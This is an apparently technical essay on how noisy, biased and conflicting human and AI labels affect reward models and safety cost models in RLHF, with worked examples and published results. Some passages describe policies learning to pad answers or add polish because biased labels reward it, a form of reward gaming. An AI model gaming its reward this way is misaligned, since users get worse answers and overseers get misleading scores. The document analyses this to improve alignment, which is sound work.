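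An annotator's preference for length or a confident tone is harder to notice, because it may be consistent. De Langis and colleagues show a pair of responses to a user who asks for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One tentatively suggests teriyaki or Cajun seasoning. The other is longer and asserts that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, yet the annotator chose it as more helpful. This single example can't show that annotators habitually choose this way.

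There is stronger evidence that length can greatly affect an AI judge's verdicts. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, reports each win rate with and without a correction for length. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), the correction raised one model's win rate from 12.3% to 28.6%.

### Four ways to measure error

A developer rarely knows the correct answer, so every measure compares a label with some substitute for it.

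| Measure | What it compares the label with | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat questions | The same annotator's later answer | Misses mistakes the annotator makes every time |
| Agreement rate | Another annotator's answer | Misses shared mistakes; counts differences of opinion as error |
| Expert audit | An expert's or researcher's answer | Misses mistakes the auditor shares |
| Model estimate | The prediction of a model trained on the labels | Misses regular mistakes; counts some surprising but correct labels as error |

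In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where their first preference had been slight, and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). It would be hard to defend all these changes of mind as considered judgements, but some of the pairs were probably too close to have a right answer.

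Annotators can also be consistent with themselves but disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Each annotator rated repeated pairs consistently, but agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking only repeated ratings would have missed this disagreement and made the labels seem much more reliable than they were.

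An agreement rate converts into an error rate under strong assumptions. Suppose each pair has one right answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Agreement of two thirds then implies that each annotator is wrong 21% of the time. Crowdworkers in a study by de Langis and colleagues matched HH-RLHF's original labels 59% of the time, which would imply an error rate of 29%. The true error rate could be higher or lower than these estimates, because differences of opinion raise them and shared mistakes lower them.

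High agreement can also mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test items met a requirement. One accepted all 200 and the other 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Chance agreement at those acceptance rates is also 99.5%, which makes kappa 0. Safety data has the same problem if most responses are harmless, because two annotators who approve everything will agree perfectly and miss every dangerous response.

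Expert audits usually make labels look better than agreement rates do. In Safe RLHF, researchers approved at least 90% of the labels they checked, although pairs of annotators agreed only about two thirds of the time. One likely reason is that the researchers' contract let them reject bad batches. Another is that an auditor who sees the label can accept either answer to a close pair, while two annotators working separately will often choose different answers.

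### From 1.44% to 47.77%

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published model-based estimates for five datasets in May 2026.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged as probably wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
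| SHP | People | 47.77% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that takes a classifier's predictions for examples outside the classifier's training data and flags labels that those predictions confidently contradict. The threshold for confidence depends on the data. If responses labelled "unsafe" have an average predicted probability of 0.9 of being unsafe, a response labelled "safe" with a 0.95 predicted probability of being unsafe looks mislabelled. Pan and colleagues divided the number of flagged labels by the total number of labels, and they report no human check of the flagged ones.

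The 1.44% is compatible with the agreement rates of about two thirds in Safe RLHF and BeaverTails, which come from the same research group, because the figures measure different things. Pan and colleagues worked with single responses, and for PKU-SafeRLHF they reduced the severity scale to two classes, high and low. That is close to the yes-or-no safety label, on which BeaverTails annotators agreed 82% of the time. The rates of about two thirds are for comparisons between responses, many of which pair two safe or two unsafe ones.

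Close cases widen the gap further. Suppose 35% of pairs are clear, with slips in 1% of answers, and the other 65% are so close that annotators choose at random. Two annotators will then agree on 67% of all pairs. A good classifier predicts about 0.5 for the close pairs, which gives no reason to flag either answer, so it can flag only the slips, which are 0.35% of all labels. The classifier also learns any habit the annotators share. If they mark every mention of a drug as harmful, the classifier will too, and it won't flag those labels.

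The highest estimates are just as hard to take literally. The estimate for HH-RLHF covers 321,600 labels, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training set. This suggests that Pan and colleagues split each pair into one "good" and one "bad" response, although they don't describe the procedure explicitly. If so, correct comparisons can produce labels that look wrong. Suppose one prompt has responses of quality 8 and 9 out of 10, and another has responses of quality 3 and 4. Perfect annotators would reject the 8 and choose the 4, so the 8 would be labeled "bad" and the 4 "good". A classifier that sees single responses will predict the opposite and may flag both labels.

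If the classifier can't tell the two classes apart, its thresholds settle near 0.5 and it contradicts about half the labels. SHP's 47.77% is close to that. SHP takes its preferences from Reddit upvotes, which also reflect when a comment appeared and who saw it, so many of its labels may well be poor. But a poor classifier would also produce a high estimate. A low estimate shows mainly that the labels are predictable, so Pan and colleagues go too far when they treat the low figures for the first three datasets as evidence that those labels are reliable enough to serve as the truth in tests.

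### What mistakes do to the scores

Suppose annotators prefer response A with a probability of 0.90 when they answer carefully, and a faulty program then reverses 20% of all answers at random. A now wins with a probability of

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74.

The Bradley–Terry score gap falls from ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. Other gaps shrink by different amounts.

| True preference | True gap | Preference after 20% flips | Fitted gap | Share of gap left |
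|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 29% |

A still beats B in every row, and would for any flip rate below 50%. The flips mainly increase the amount of data needed, since telling a slight preference from a tie takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons. They also shrink large gaps more than small ones, so a developer can't undo the effect by multiplying all the scores by a constant. No gap can exceed 1.39, however obvious the better response is.

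Systematic labeling mistakes can change how the reward model ranks responses. Say a short, accurate answer should get a reward 0.5 higher than a long, padded one, so that careful annotators would choose it 62% of the time. If hurried annotators judge as though the extra length adds 1.0 to the reward, the padded answer comes out 0.5 higher instead, and they choose it 62% of the time. Collecting more of these labels makes the reward model's estimate more precise without correcting the ranking, and the policy then learns to pad its answers.

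Even random label flips can do harm when a learned cost is held to a threshold. For example, if a policy gives nine responses with a cost of −0.5 and one with a cost of +5, their average is +0.05, just above a limit of zero. If the costs are learned from the safety labels alone and 20% of those labels flip, the nine costs become −0.30 and the tenth becomes +1.36. The flips don't move the zero point, but they remove most of the dangerous response's cost. The average falls to −0.13, so the policy passes.

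A strict limit has the opposite problem. If the cost model matched the label frequencies exactly, 20% flips would prevent any response from having a cost below −1.39. A limit of −3, like the one in Safe RLHF's later rounds, could then never be met, and the multiplier would keep rising. Real networks don't match label frequencies that closely. Published cost models give average costs below −10, which shows how far they extrapolate, so the size and even the direction of the effect are hard to predict.

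One-sided labeling mistakes shift the point where the learned cost is zero. Suppose annotators miss the danger in 20% of the cases where they would otherwise have answered "unsafe", but never make the opposite mistake. A response that should get 60% "unsafe" labels then gets 48%, and its cost drops just below zero.

Some evidence suggests that careless annotators underrate harm. Ghafouri and colleagues measured annotators' consistency in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, by comparing each person's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. The less consistent half rated harm 13 points lower on average. This may partly be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless annotators do underrate harm, treating their answers as random noise will make a cost model too lenient.

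### Adding an error term to the likelihood

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how often labels flip. If f is the flip rate and P the Bradley–Terry probability, the fit uses

P′ = (1 − f) × P + f × (1 − P).

With f = 0.2, an observed share of 0.74 gives a corrected share of 0.90 and a gap of 2.20. The 2017 assumption that 10% of answers are random gives the same formula with f = 0.05, because half of random answers are correct by chance.

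The recovered gap depends heavily on f. If the true flip rate is 20%, assuming 10% gives a gap of 1.39, while assuming 25% gives 3.89. Overestimating the noise is the worse mistake here, because the formula then treats labelers' ordinary doubt as confident preferences whose labels were flipped.

Pan and colleagues included one such method, F-correction, in a test on severity labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. They flipped 20% of the training labels and measured how far each model's predictions were from the unflipped test labels.

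| Method | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.089 | 0.273 |
| Error term (F-correction) | 0.083 | 0.113 |
| Filtering by loss (Co-Teaching) | 0.082 | 0.245 |
| ILDE, the closest rival to SelectiveRM | 0.062 | 0.190 |
| Optimal transport (SelectiveRM) | 0.057 | 0.074 |

The error term looks very different in the two columns. A model that classified every response correctly but shrank its predictions to 0.2 and 0.8 would have an absolute error of 0.2, so shrinkage probably explains most of the ordinary fit's 0.273. F-correction appears to undo much of this shrinkage. But moving predictions back toward 0 and 1 also makes the wrong ones more extreme, and squared error penalizes those heavily. The benefit may be small for a reward that only has to rank responses, but it is larger for a cost model because the size of its scores matters.

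### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A single flip rate treats all annotators alike. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative that multiplies the score gap by a reliability factor for each person. With a gap of 2.2, a factor of 0.48 lowers the probability of choosing the better response from 0.90 to 0.74, the same as flipping 20% of the labels. On an obvious pair with a gap of 6, the same factor gives 0.95, while 20% flips give 0.80. A developer can use a few such obvious pairs to tell an annotator with a low reliability factor from one whose labels are randomly flipped. One factor per person is still crude because someone may judge cooking advice well and medical advice badly. Liu and colleagues cite newer work that lets the factor vary with the topic.

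RGPO, a method Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, estimates each annotator's reliability from the votes. It measures reliability as how often the annotator answers "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true answer. Because the true answers are unknown, RGPO infers the most likely answer to each comparison from the votes and the current reliability estimates, then updates the estimates to fit those answers, and repeats.

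Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. Ignoring ties, the odds for A are (0.6 / 0.4)² × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.25, so B has an 80% probability of being the right answer even though it lost the vote. RGPO then drops comparisons where a tie is the most likely answer and gives more weight to the remaining ones when reliable annotators agree. The weighting is mild, since in the version used for the main results, a comparison that splits reliable annotators evenly still gets 57% of the weight of a unanimous one.

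Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on MultiPref to separate the effects of these steps.

| Labels used for training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, least confident answers removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without estimated labels | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
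| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The estimated labels matter more than the weights, which on their own lowered the Arena-Hard result. Some of the gain may come from dropping close pairs, since the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%. Removing answers that annotators had marked as uncertain is a much simpler method, and it gave about half the improvement on Arena-Hard. Across two models, two datasets and three training methods, RGPO improved 32 of 36 results. The four that fell were all for the stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B.

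Reliability estimates are higher for annotators who agree with each other, even when they agree because of a shared bias. If three of five annotators favour long answers, those three will tend to be rated as reliable and the two careful ones as poor. The estimates also require enough answers from each person. In MultiPref, the lowest scores belonged mostly to people who had labelled very few pairs.

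### Noise-robust fitting with optimal transport

SelectiveRM, the method Pan and colleagues propose, looks for labels that clash with those of similar responses. Optimal transport is a way of matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Here one collection holds the labelled responses and the other holds the model's predictions. Matching response i's label to the prediction for response j costs

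distance between the texts² + prediction loss.

A match is good if the two texts are similar and the label fits the prediction. The program matches only a fraction κ of the data and leaves out the labels that match worst. Each matched label then trains the prediction it is paired with.

If four of five nearly identical responses are labelled unsafe and one is labelled safe, a model might give each a 0.9 probability of being unsafe. The loss is then 0.11 for each "unsafe" label and 2.30 for the "safe" label. Setting κ = 0.8 keeps the 80% of labels with the lowest loss, which removes the "safe" label. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus Cleanlab's noise estimate.

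SelectiveRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets tested, though its lead over ILDE was small. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on SelectiveRM's rewards, 74.5% of its responses on HarmBench were safe, as judged by another AI model, compared with 72.7% with the ordinary reward model. On FFT, a harder set of toxic requests, the share rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

The test somewhat favours the method because the artificial flips were random within each class. Pan and colleagues argue that real mistakes concentrate on complex or ambiguous prompts, and they acknowledge that the method may fail when mistakes form a consistent pattern. A preference for longer responses is one such pattern, since it affects similar responses in the same way and no label stands out as odd.

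### Filtering and the hard cases it removes

Any filter that leaves out labels risks discarding correct ones that look surprising. If four of five similar responses give a safe adult dose and the fifth gives the same dose for a child, the fifth should be labeled differently, but a filter based on similarity may remove its label.

A filter can remove more correct but surprising labels than wrong ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and 100 are correct but surprising. A filter that catches 90% of the wrong labels and half of the surprising ones removes 45 mistakes and 50 correct labels. The error rate falls from 5% to about 0.6%, but the dataset loses half of its correct but surprising labels. If a developer trusted the 38.97% estimate for HH-RLHF and set κ accordingly, the program would ignore well over a third of the dataset.

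Removing unsure answers may make the model exaggerate the differences between responses, because it then trains mostly on clear wins and has few examples of nearly equal responses. For a cost model, it also removes cases near zero, which show where the border between safe and unsafe responses lies.

Filtering out annotators instead of individual labels can also change the verdicts. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining labels would be better. Screening annotators in advance by demographic, ideological or psychological traits wouldn't work, since these traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. It is safer to send flagged labels to a second annotator than to discard them. This costs more, but surprising labels can then be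 kept if they hold up.

### Crowdworkers, experts and AI models

AI judges are much cheaper than human annotators. De Langis and colleagues paid crowdworkers $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or about 30 cents per comparison. The average comparison had 356 words. If an AI judge uses 1,000 tokens to read it and explain a verdict, the cost is between 0.2 and 1.5 cents, based on the prices that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts cost more than crowdworkers, and trained annotators are scarce. Only about a third of the candidates for Safe RLHF passed the entry test.

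Accuracy is harder to compare, because none of these studies gives the same safety questions to all three kinds of annotator. The Cleanlab estimates don't show which kind is most accurate. They range from 3.58% to 47.77% for human-labelled datasets, and AI-labelled UltraFeedback falls within that range, so the type of data matters more in these estimates than who labelled it.

Wang and colleagues examined the reasons AI judges gave for their choices on HelpSteer3, a dataset with written human critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined the right choice with a flawed critique 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34% and a smaller judge model 44%. In one example about the French Revolution, the judge correctly chose the more accurate answer but praised its structure and called both answers factually correct. By the same reasoning, the judge would have chosen the inaccurate answer if it had been better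 organised. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored all the critiques, including its own, by comparing them with the human ones. Its scoring agreed with human checks on 45 of 49 test examples.

That agreement depended on the human critiques. Without a human critique for reference, Gemini's accuracy at judging critiques fell from 92% to 73%, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 86% to 49%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 49 examples, but the drops are large enough that unsupervised AI audits seem unwise.

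Asking several annotators also helps less when they share a bias. If five people independently err 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time. Asking one AI model five times brings little improvement if it makes the same mistake each time, and different models may make the same mistakes too. Crowdworkers vary more, but they may all not know, for example, which dose of a medicine is dangerous. Asking more of them won't reveal the error, but a pharmacist might notice it.

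The advantage of using an AI model for safety labels is that it can apply a detailed written rule to every response. Under the judge prompt used by Pan and colleagues, a polite reply with harmful content is unsafe and a curt refusal is safe, which addresses a judge's preference for polite responses. But an omission in the rule then affects every label. It makes sense to use AI models for the clear cases and pay experts to label borderline cases and those where a mistake could injure someone.

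Experts should also check a random sample of the AI labels. If they find 25 mistakes among 500, the overall error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. But if only 2% of responses are unsafe, the sample will contain about ten unsafe responses, too few to estimate how often the AI model labels unsafe responses as safe. The experts therefore need a second sample with many more responses likely to be unsafe, including some that the AI model labelled safe.

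## When annotators disagree or have no settled preference

Careful relabelling removes mistakes, but it can't produce one right answer when annotators want different things. Suppose three equally large groups rank responses A, B and C in rotated orders:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose a chatbot's annotators fall into three equal groups. Two of the groups prefer response A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so whichever response the chatbot gives, two thirds of the annotators prefer a particular alternative. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is 67% to 33%.

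Equal scores at least don't favour any option. If annotators never compare A with C, however, A's fitted score is 0.69 higher than B's, and B's is 0.69 higher than C's. These scores match the recorded comparisons perfectly, but they imply that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, when only 33% do.

Suppose 80% of annotators slightly prefer response X to response Y, while the other 20% find X seriously harmful. The fitted gap is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = +1.39 in favour of X. If X is worth 1 more than Y to each person in the majority and 20 less to each person in the minority, the average difference is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2, so Y is better. If the minority only mildly dislikes X, at −1 each, the average difference is +0.6 and X is better. Annotators give the same answers in both cases, so the fitted gap is +1.39 regardless of how severe the harm is.

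### What a vote count leaves out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises school leavers on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot on their comparisons removes this information from its answers. The majority then have slightly less to read, but poorer students may lose their chance of getting a degree.

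They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule, when all pairs are equally common. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. Each comparison counts as one vote, however much is at stake for the voter. They also prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit using only comparisons, even with unlimited data. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that standard fitting gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

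The ranking is correct if differences between people affect all responses in the same way, like random noise of equal size. Many differences in taste may come close enough to meeting this condition. The grant information doesn't meet it, because it matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

Cycles seem to be a smaller problem than lost severity, at least in one large dataset. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) looked for them in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, more than the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). But the best set of scores lost only about 0.003 bits of information per vote, and the evidence for cycles weakened when ties counted as half wins. The analysis averaged over all kinds of prompts,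 which could hide stronger cycles on contested subjects or create cycles that no individual holds.

### Who wants what

A 50–50 split can mean that half the public firmly prefers each option, that everyone wavers, or that nobody cares. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot be used to distinguish these cases. Asking the same person twice and offering "no preference" as an answer makes it possible to distinguish them.

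| Situation | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Subtracting the third column from the second shows how much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. If different people disagree 45% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 15% of the time, stable differences account for 30 percentage points. This assumes that annotators make a fresh judgement the second time. If they remember and repeat their first answers, the calculation will overstate the stable differences.

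Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on artificial data, with 512 ordinary answers to each question and up to 64 extra answers of each kind. No developer could collect that many answers for every pair, but doing so for a few hundred contested pairs would be manageable.

Knowing that annotators fall into camps still doesn't reveal what each camp wants. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is the compromise that nobody ranks last. If the two halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits 50–50, but the compromise is A. Single comparisons from different people can't distinguish these cases. A ranking of all three responses from each person can, and so can all three pairwise comparisons from each person, if the records show who made each comparison.

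*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) makes the general case for rankings of three or more responses when annotators belong to unknown types. An earlier version, *DPO with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025), introduces a method that alternates between guessing each annotator's type and training on those guesses. Even a developer who wants a single policy for everyone needs information about annotators' types. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that the best single policy maximises the average reward across types, which a developer can learn reliably with full feedback from each type.

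### How far safety judgements differ between groups

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings on average, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Yet demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. In a separate model, features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

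The 2.3% somewhat understates the role of traits, because most of the variation in ratings comes from differences between prompts. On the other hand, Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, where opinions can differ most. A sample of 100 is also too small to learn much about subgroups such as older religious women.

A second collection, *DICES Dataset* (2023), contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations along with each rater's gender, age and ethnicity. According to *GRASP* (2023), which analyses disagreement between groups, one part was designed to have about equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic categories. White raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did, and multiracial raters significantly less. A single label therefore describes the views of some groups better than others.

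Judgements differ between demographic groups, but an annotator's background predicts little about a particular judgement. Most of the disagreement lies within groups, so a separate reward model for each group would still average most of it away.

Forcing a choice can also make people look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three responses to each of 107 prompts were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, a majority approved at least two responses, so picking a single winner would discard an answer most people accepted. For instance, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

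The 79% is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants approved 65% of all responses, and if those approvals had been random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers made sense to them. The study was also about acceptability, not safety.

### Answers with no preference behind them

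In April 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues argued that many annotation answers don't express a preference. Standard training assumes that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers recovers what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two assumptions, whereas researchers who study disagreement have mostly questioned the third.

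They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In a 1964 study of political opinion, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Later work showed that a "don't know" option changes the results considerably, and that people judge a treatment differently depending on whether they read about 90% survival or 10% mortality. From this literature, Ghafouri and colleagues take three kinds of answer:

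| Kind of answer | What happens when the question returns | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | Much the same answer, even with new wording | Train on it |
| Preference constructed on the spot | The answer depends on what the wording brings to mind | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| No preference | The answer varies with no visible reason | Remove or give little weight |

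A separate category covers failures of measurement, such as a misread task. A related failure is harder to detect. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both can apply their reading consistently.

Of the 44 inconsistent repeat ratings found in PRISM, 25 were classed as showing no preference and 14 as showing a preference constructed on the spot. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In PluriHarms, where the prompts varied in wording, one person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a request with the same meaning 0.

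These figures don't show how common the problem is. The 25 are 57% of the 44 inconsistent cases, not of all answers. The classification also depends partly on content. By definition, a case counts as "no preference" if its content offers no plausible basis for one, so it is unsurprising that greetings were put in that category. In PluriHarms, ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and by no more than 15 in 71%, but these percentages come from only three pairs of prompts. All of these results are also based on scores on a 100-point scale, and someone who doesn't know whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to an insult.

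The best reply is that if people choose A over B in 75% of contexts, a reward model that predicts this is useful, whether or not anyone held the preference before being asked. Answers with no preference behind them behave like random errors, which shrink the gap between the fitted rewards without changing their order. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that training on a weak but real tendency can be defensible, and that judgements of clear differences in quality are probably sound.

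But the reply assumes that the influences on annotators' answers vary from case to case. If every annotator sees the same leading instruction, or one response always sounds more official, the error is in the same direction each time and the model learns it as a value. A sensible first step is to repeat and reword a small share of the questions, but most large preference datasets don't include these checks.

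### What people value and what they notice

Even an annotator with firm values can only apply them to what they notice. In July 2026, Xing put this into a formula for the log odds that an annotator chooses response A over B:

log odds = η + β × Δ.

Δ is how much better A is in the annotator's own view after careful thought. The attention multiplier β measures how much of that difference the annotator picks up, and η is a pull towards one response for other reasons, such as its position on the screen or its polish. If 60% of annotators choose A, the log odds are 0.4, and very different situations produce that number:

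| What is true of A | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better, and people see it | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Much better, but the difference is hard to see | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| No better, but more polished | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Worse, but much more polished | −2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Xing proves that comparisons alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because for any set of values, some combination of attention and pull reproduces the data exactly. A bigger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind won't help.

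Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if there is no pull and most annotators prefer the better option in every pair. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. C's faults are obvious next to B but not next to A, so B beats C 88% of the time, while A beats each of the others only 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit then scores A at 0.98, B at 1.11 and C at 0. It ranks B first because B beats C by such a wide margin.

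When annotators attend only weakly to the difference between two responses, it takes more comparisons to find out which is better, even if the strength of their attention, β, is known and nothing else influences their choices. The number needed grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. At β = 0, the labels contain no information about the difference.

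Annotators' choices often have a low β for the harms that matter most for safety. A 1.5-second clip can show a robot arm setting down a crate, but not the crate sliding off a minute later or the overloaded joint in the arm. A fluent answer about medication can contain one wrong number. Annotators split about evenly on such pairs, or prefer the more confident version, and the fitted reward model scores the two responses as nearly equal. If annotators also miss the danger when labeling safety, the cost model learns to rate the response as safe. Training then makes the problem worse because it rewards the policy for polish that people notice but not for fixing faults they miss.

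The remedy is to change what annotators can see. They could watch a longer clip from a second angle with the force readings displayed, or check the dose against a reference before choosing. Xing points out that choosing pairs more cleverly does not replace this unless it also increases annotators' attention. When annotators split evenly on a high-stakes pair, that is a reason to look at the pair again rather than record a tie.

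Response times might show which pairs need a second look. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Response times gave a little information about how big the difference was (0.035 bits per choice), while the choices themselves gave almost none (0.0001 bits). But judging angles is much simpler than judging prose, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not find response times useful when they tried them on chatbot comparisons.

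### Ways to handle disagreement, and what they cost

Liu and colleagues point out that a developer first has to decide whether to estimate an average, the views of a subgroup, a personal reward for each user, or a compromise that works across groups. The developer has to make this choice however much data is available.

Training a separate reward model for each type of user, or even each person, can satisfy both people who want blunt answers and people who want gentle ones. In PluriHarms, fitting safety models to individual raters improved predictions of their judgements. However, each model has less data to learn from, since 10,000 comparisons split evenly among ten types of user leave 1,000 for each. This approach also requires a record of which annotator made each comparison. Personalised rewards are better suited to tone than to safety. A user who sees nothing wrong with instructions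 for making a poison should not get a more permissive model, because other people would bear the harm.

Protecting the worst-off group, an approach associated with the 2024 method MaxMin-RLHF, means choosing the policy whose least satisfied group does best. In the example of X and Y, this selects Y whether the 20% are badly harmed or only mildly annoyed, because the rule ignores the size of the majority's gain. If one policy gives two groups rewards of 10 and 1 and another gives both 1.1, the rule chooses the second, so one group loses 8.9 and the other gains 0.1. The rule also requires rewards that are comparable between groups, which Bradley–Terry scores are not. A group whose members answer inconsistently gets compressed scores, so its losses look small. People who know the rule also have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a Borda count gives annotators a reason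 to misreport too.

A third option is to learn a distribution of scores for each response instead of one score. In one version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, each response has a mean μ and a spread s, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A contested response gets a large spread, and a cautious developer can rank responses by a low point in the distribution. With a mean of 2 and a spread of 3, the point that only 1% of the distribution falls below is −5.0. With a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, it is −0.2, so the less popular but less contested response wins.

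They tested a related version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't indicate which criterion applied. They measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to bypass safety training.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
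|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, ranked by lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses cautiously with the learned distribution led to roughly half as many failures as the single score, but accuracy was two points lower. Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, since ranking by its average did worse than the single score. The harmlessness model failed far less often, so there is reason to ask annotators about harm separately where that is still possible. The disagreement here was between two criteria, so the result is only indirect evidence about disagreement between people. A distribution fitted to comparisons also can't recover how severe a harm is, because the comparisons don't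 record it, and a wide spread may reflect hidden faults or empty answers as easily as conflicting values.

Nash learning, a game-theoretic method that Raheja and Pochhi describe in their survey, also offers a solution for cycles. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. With the three rotated rankings, this policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. This is fair to the groups, but the same question gets different answers on different days. That inconsistency is unacceptable in a rule about what the chatbot will refuse, though it is fine for a poem.

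The last option is to settle the matter with a written rule, such as "an answer that gives a dose without checking for other medicines is unsafe". Annotators then only have to say whether the rule applies, which is easier to do consistently. The rule replaces their disagreement with its writer's decision rather than discovering what people want, and it will be wrong in cases the writer did not foresee. But people outside the company can read it and object, which nobody can do with a weighted average inside a network.

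### Whose judgement sets the safety limit

A cost model fitted to safety labels resolves disagreement by majority. It assigns zero cost to a response that half the annotators would label "unsafe", and responses with negative cost pass. If 20% consider response X seriously harmful, its cost from the labels alone is ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39, so it passes. Following the average annotator can therefore allow responses that up to half of the annotators object to.

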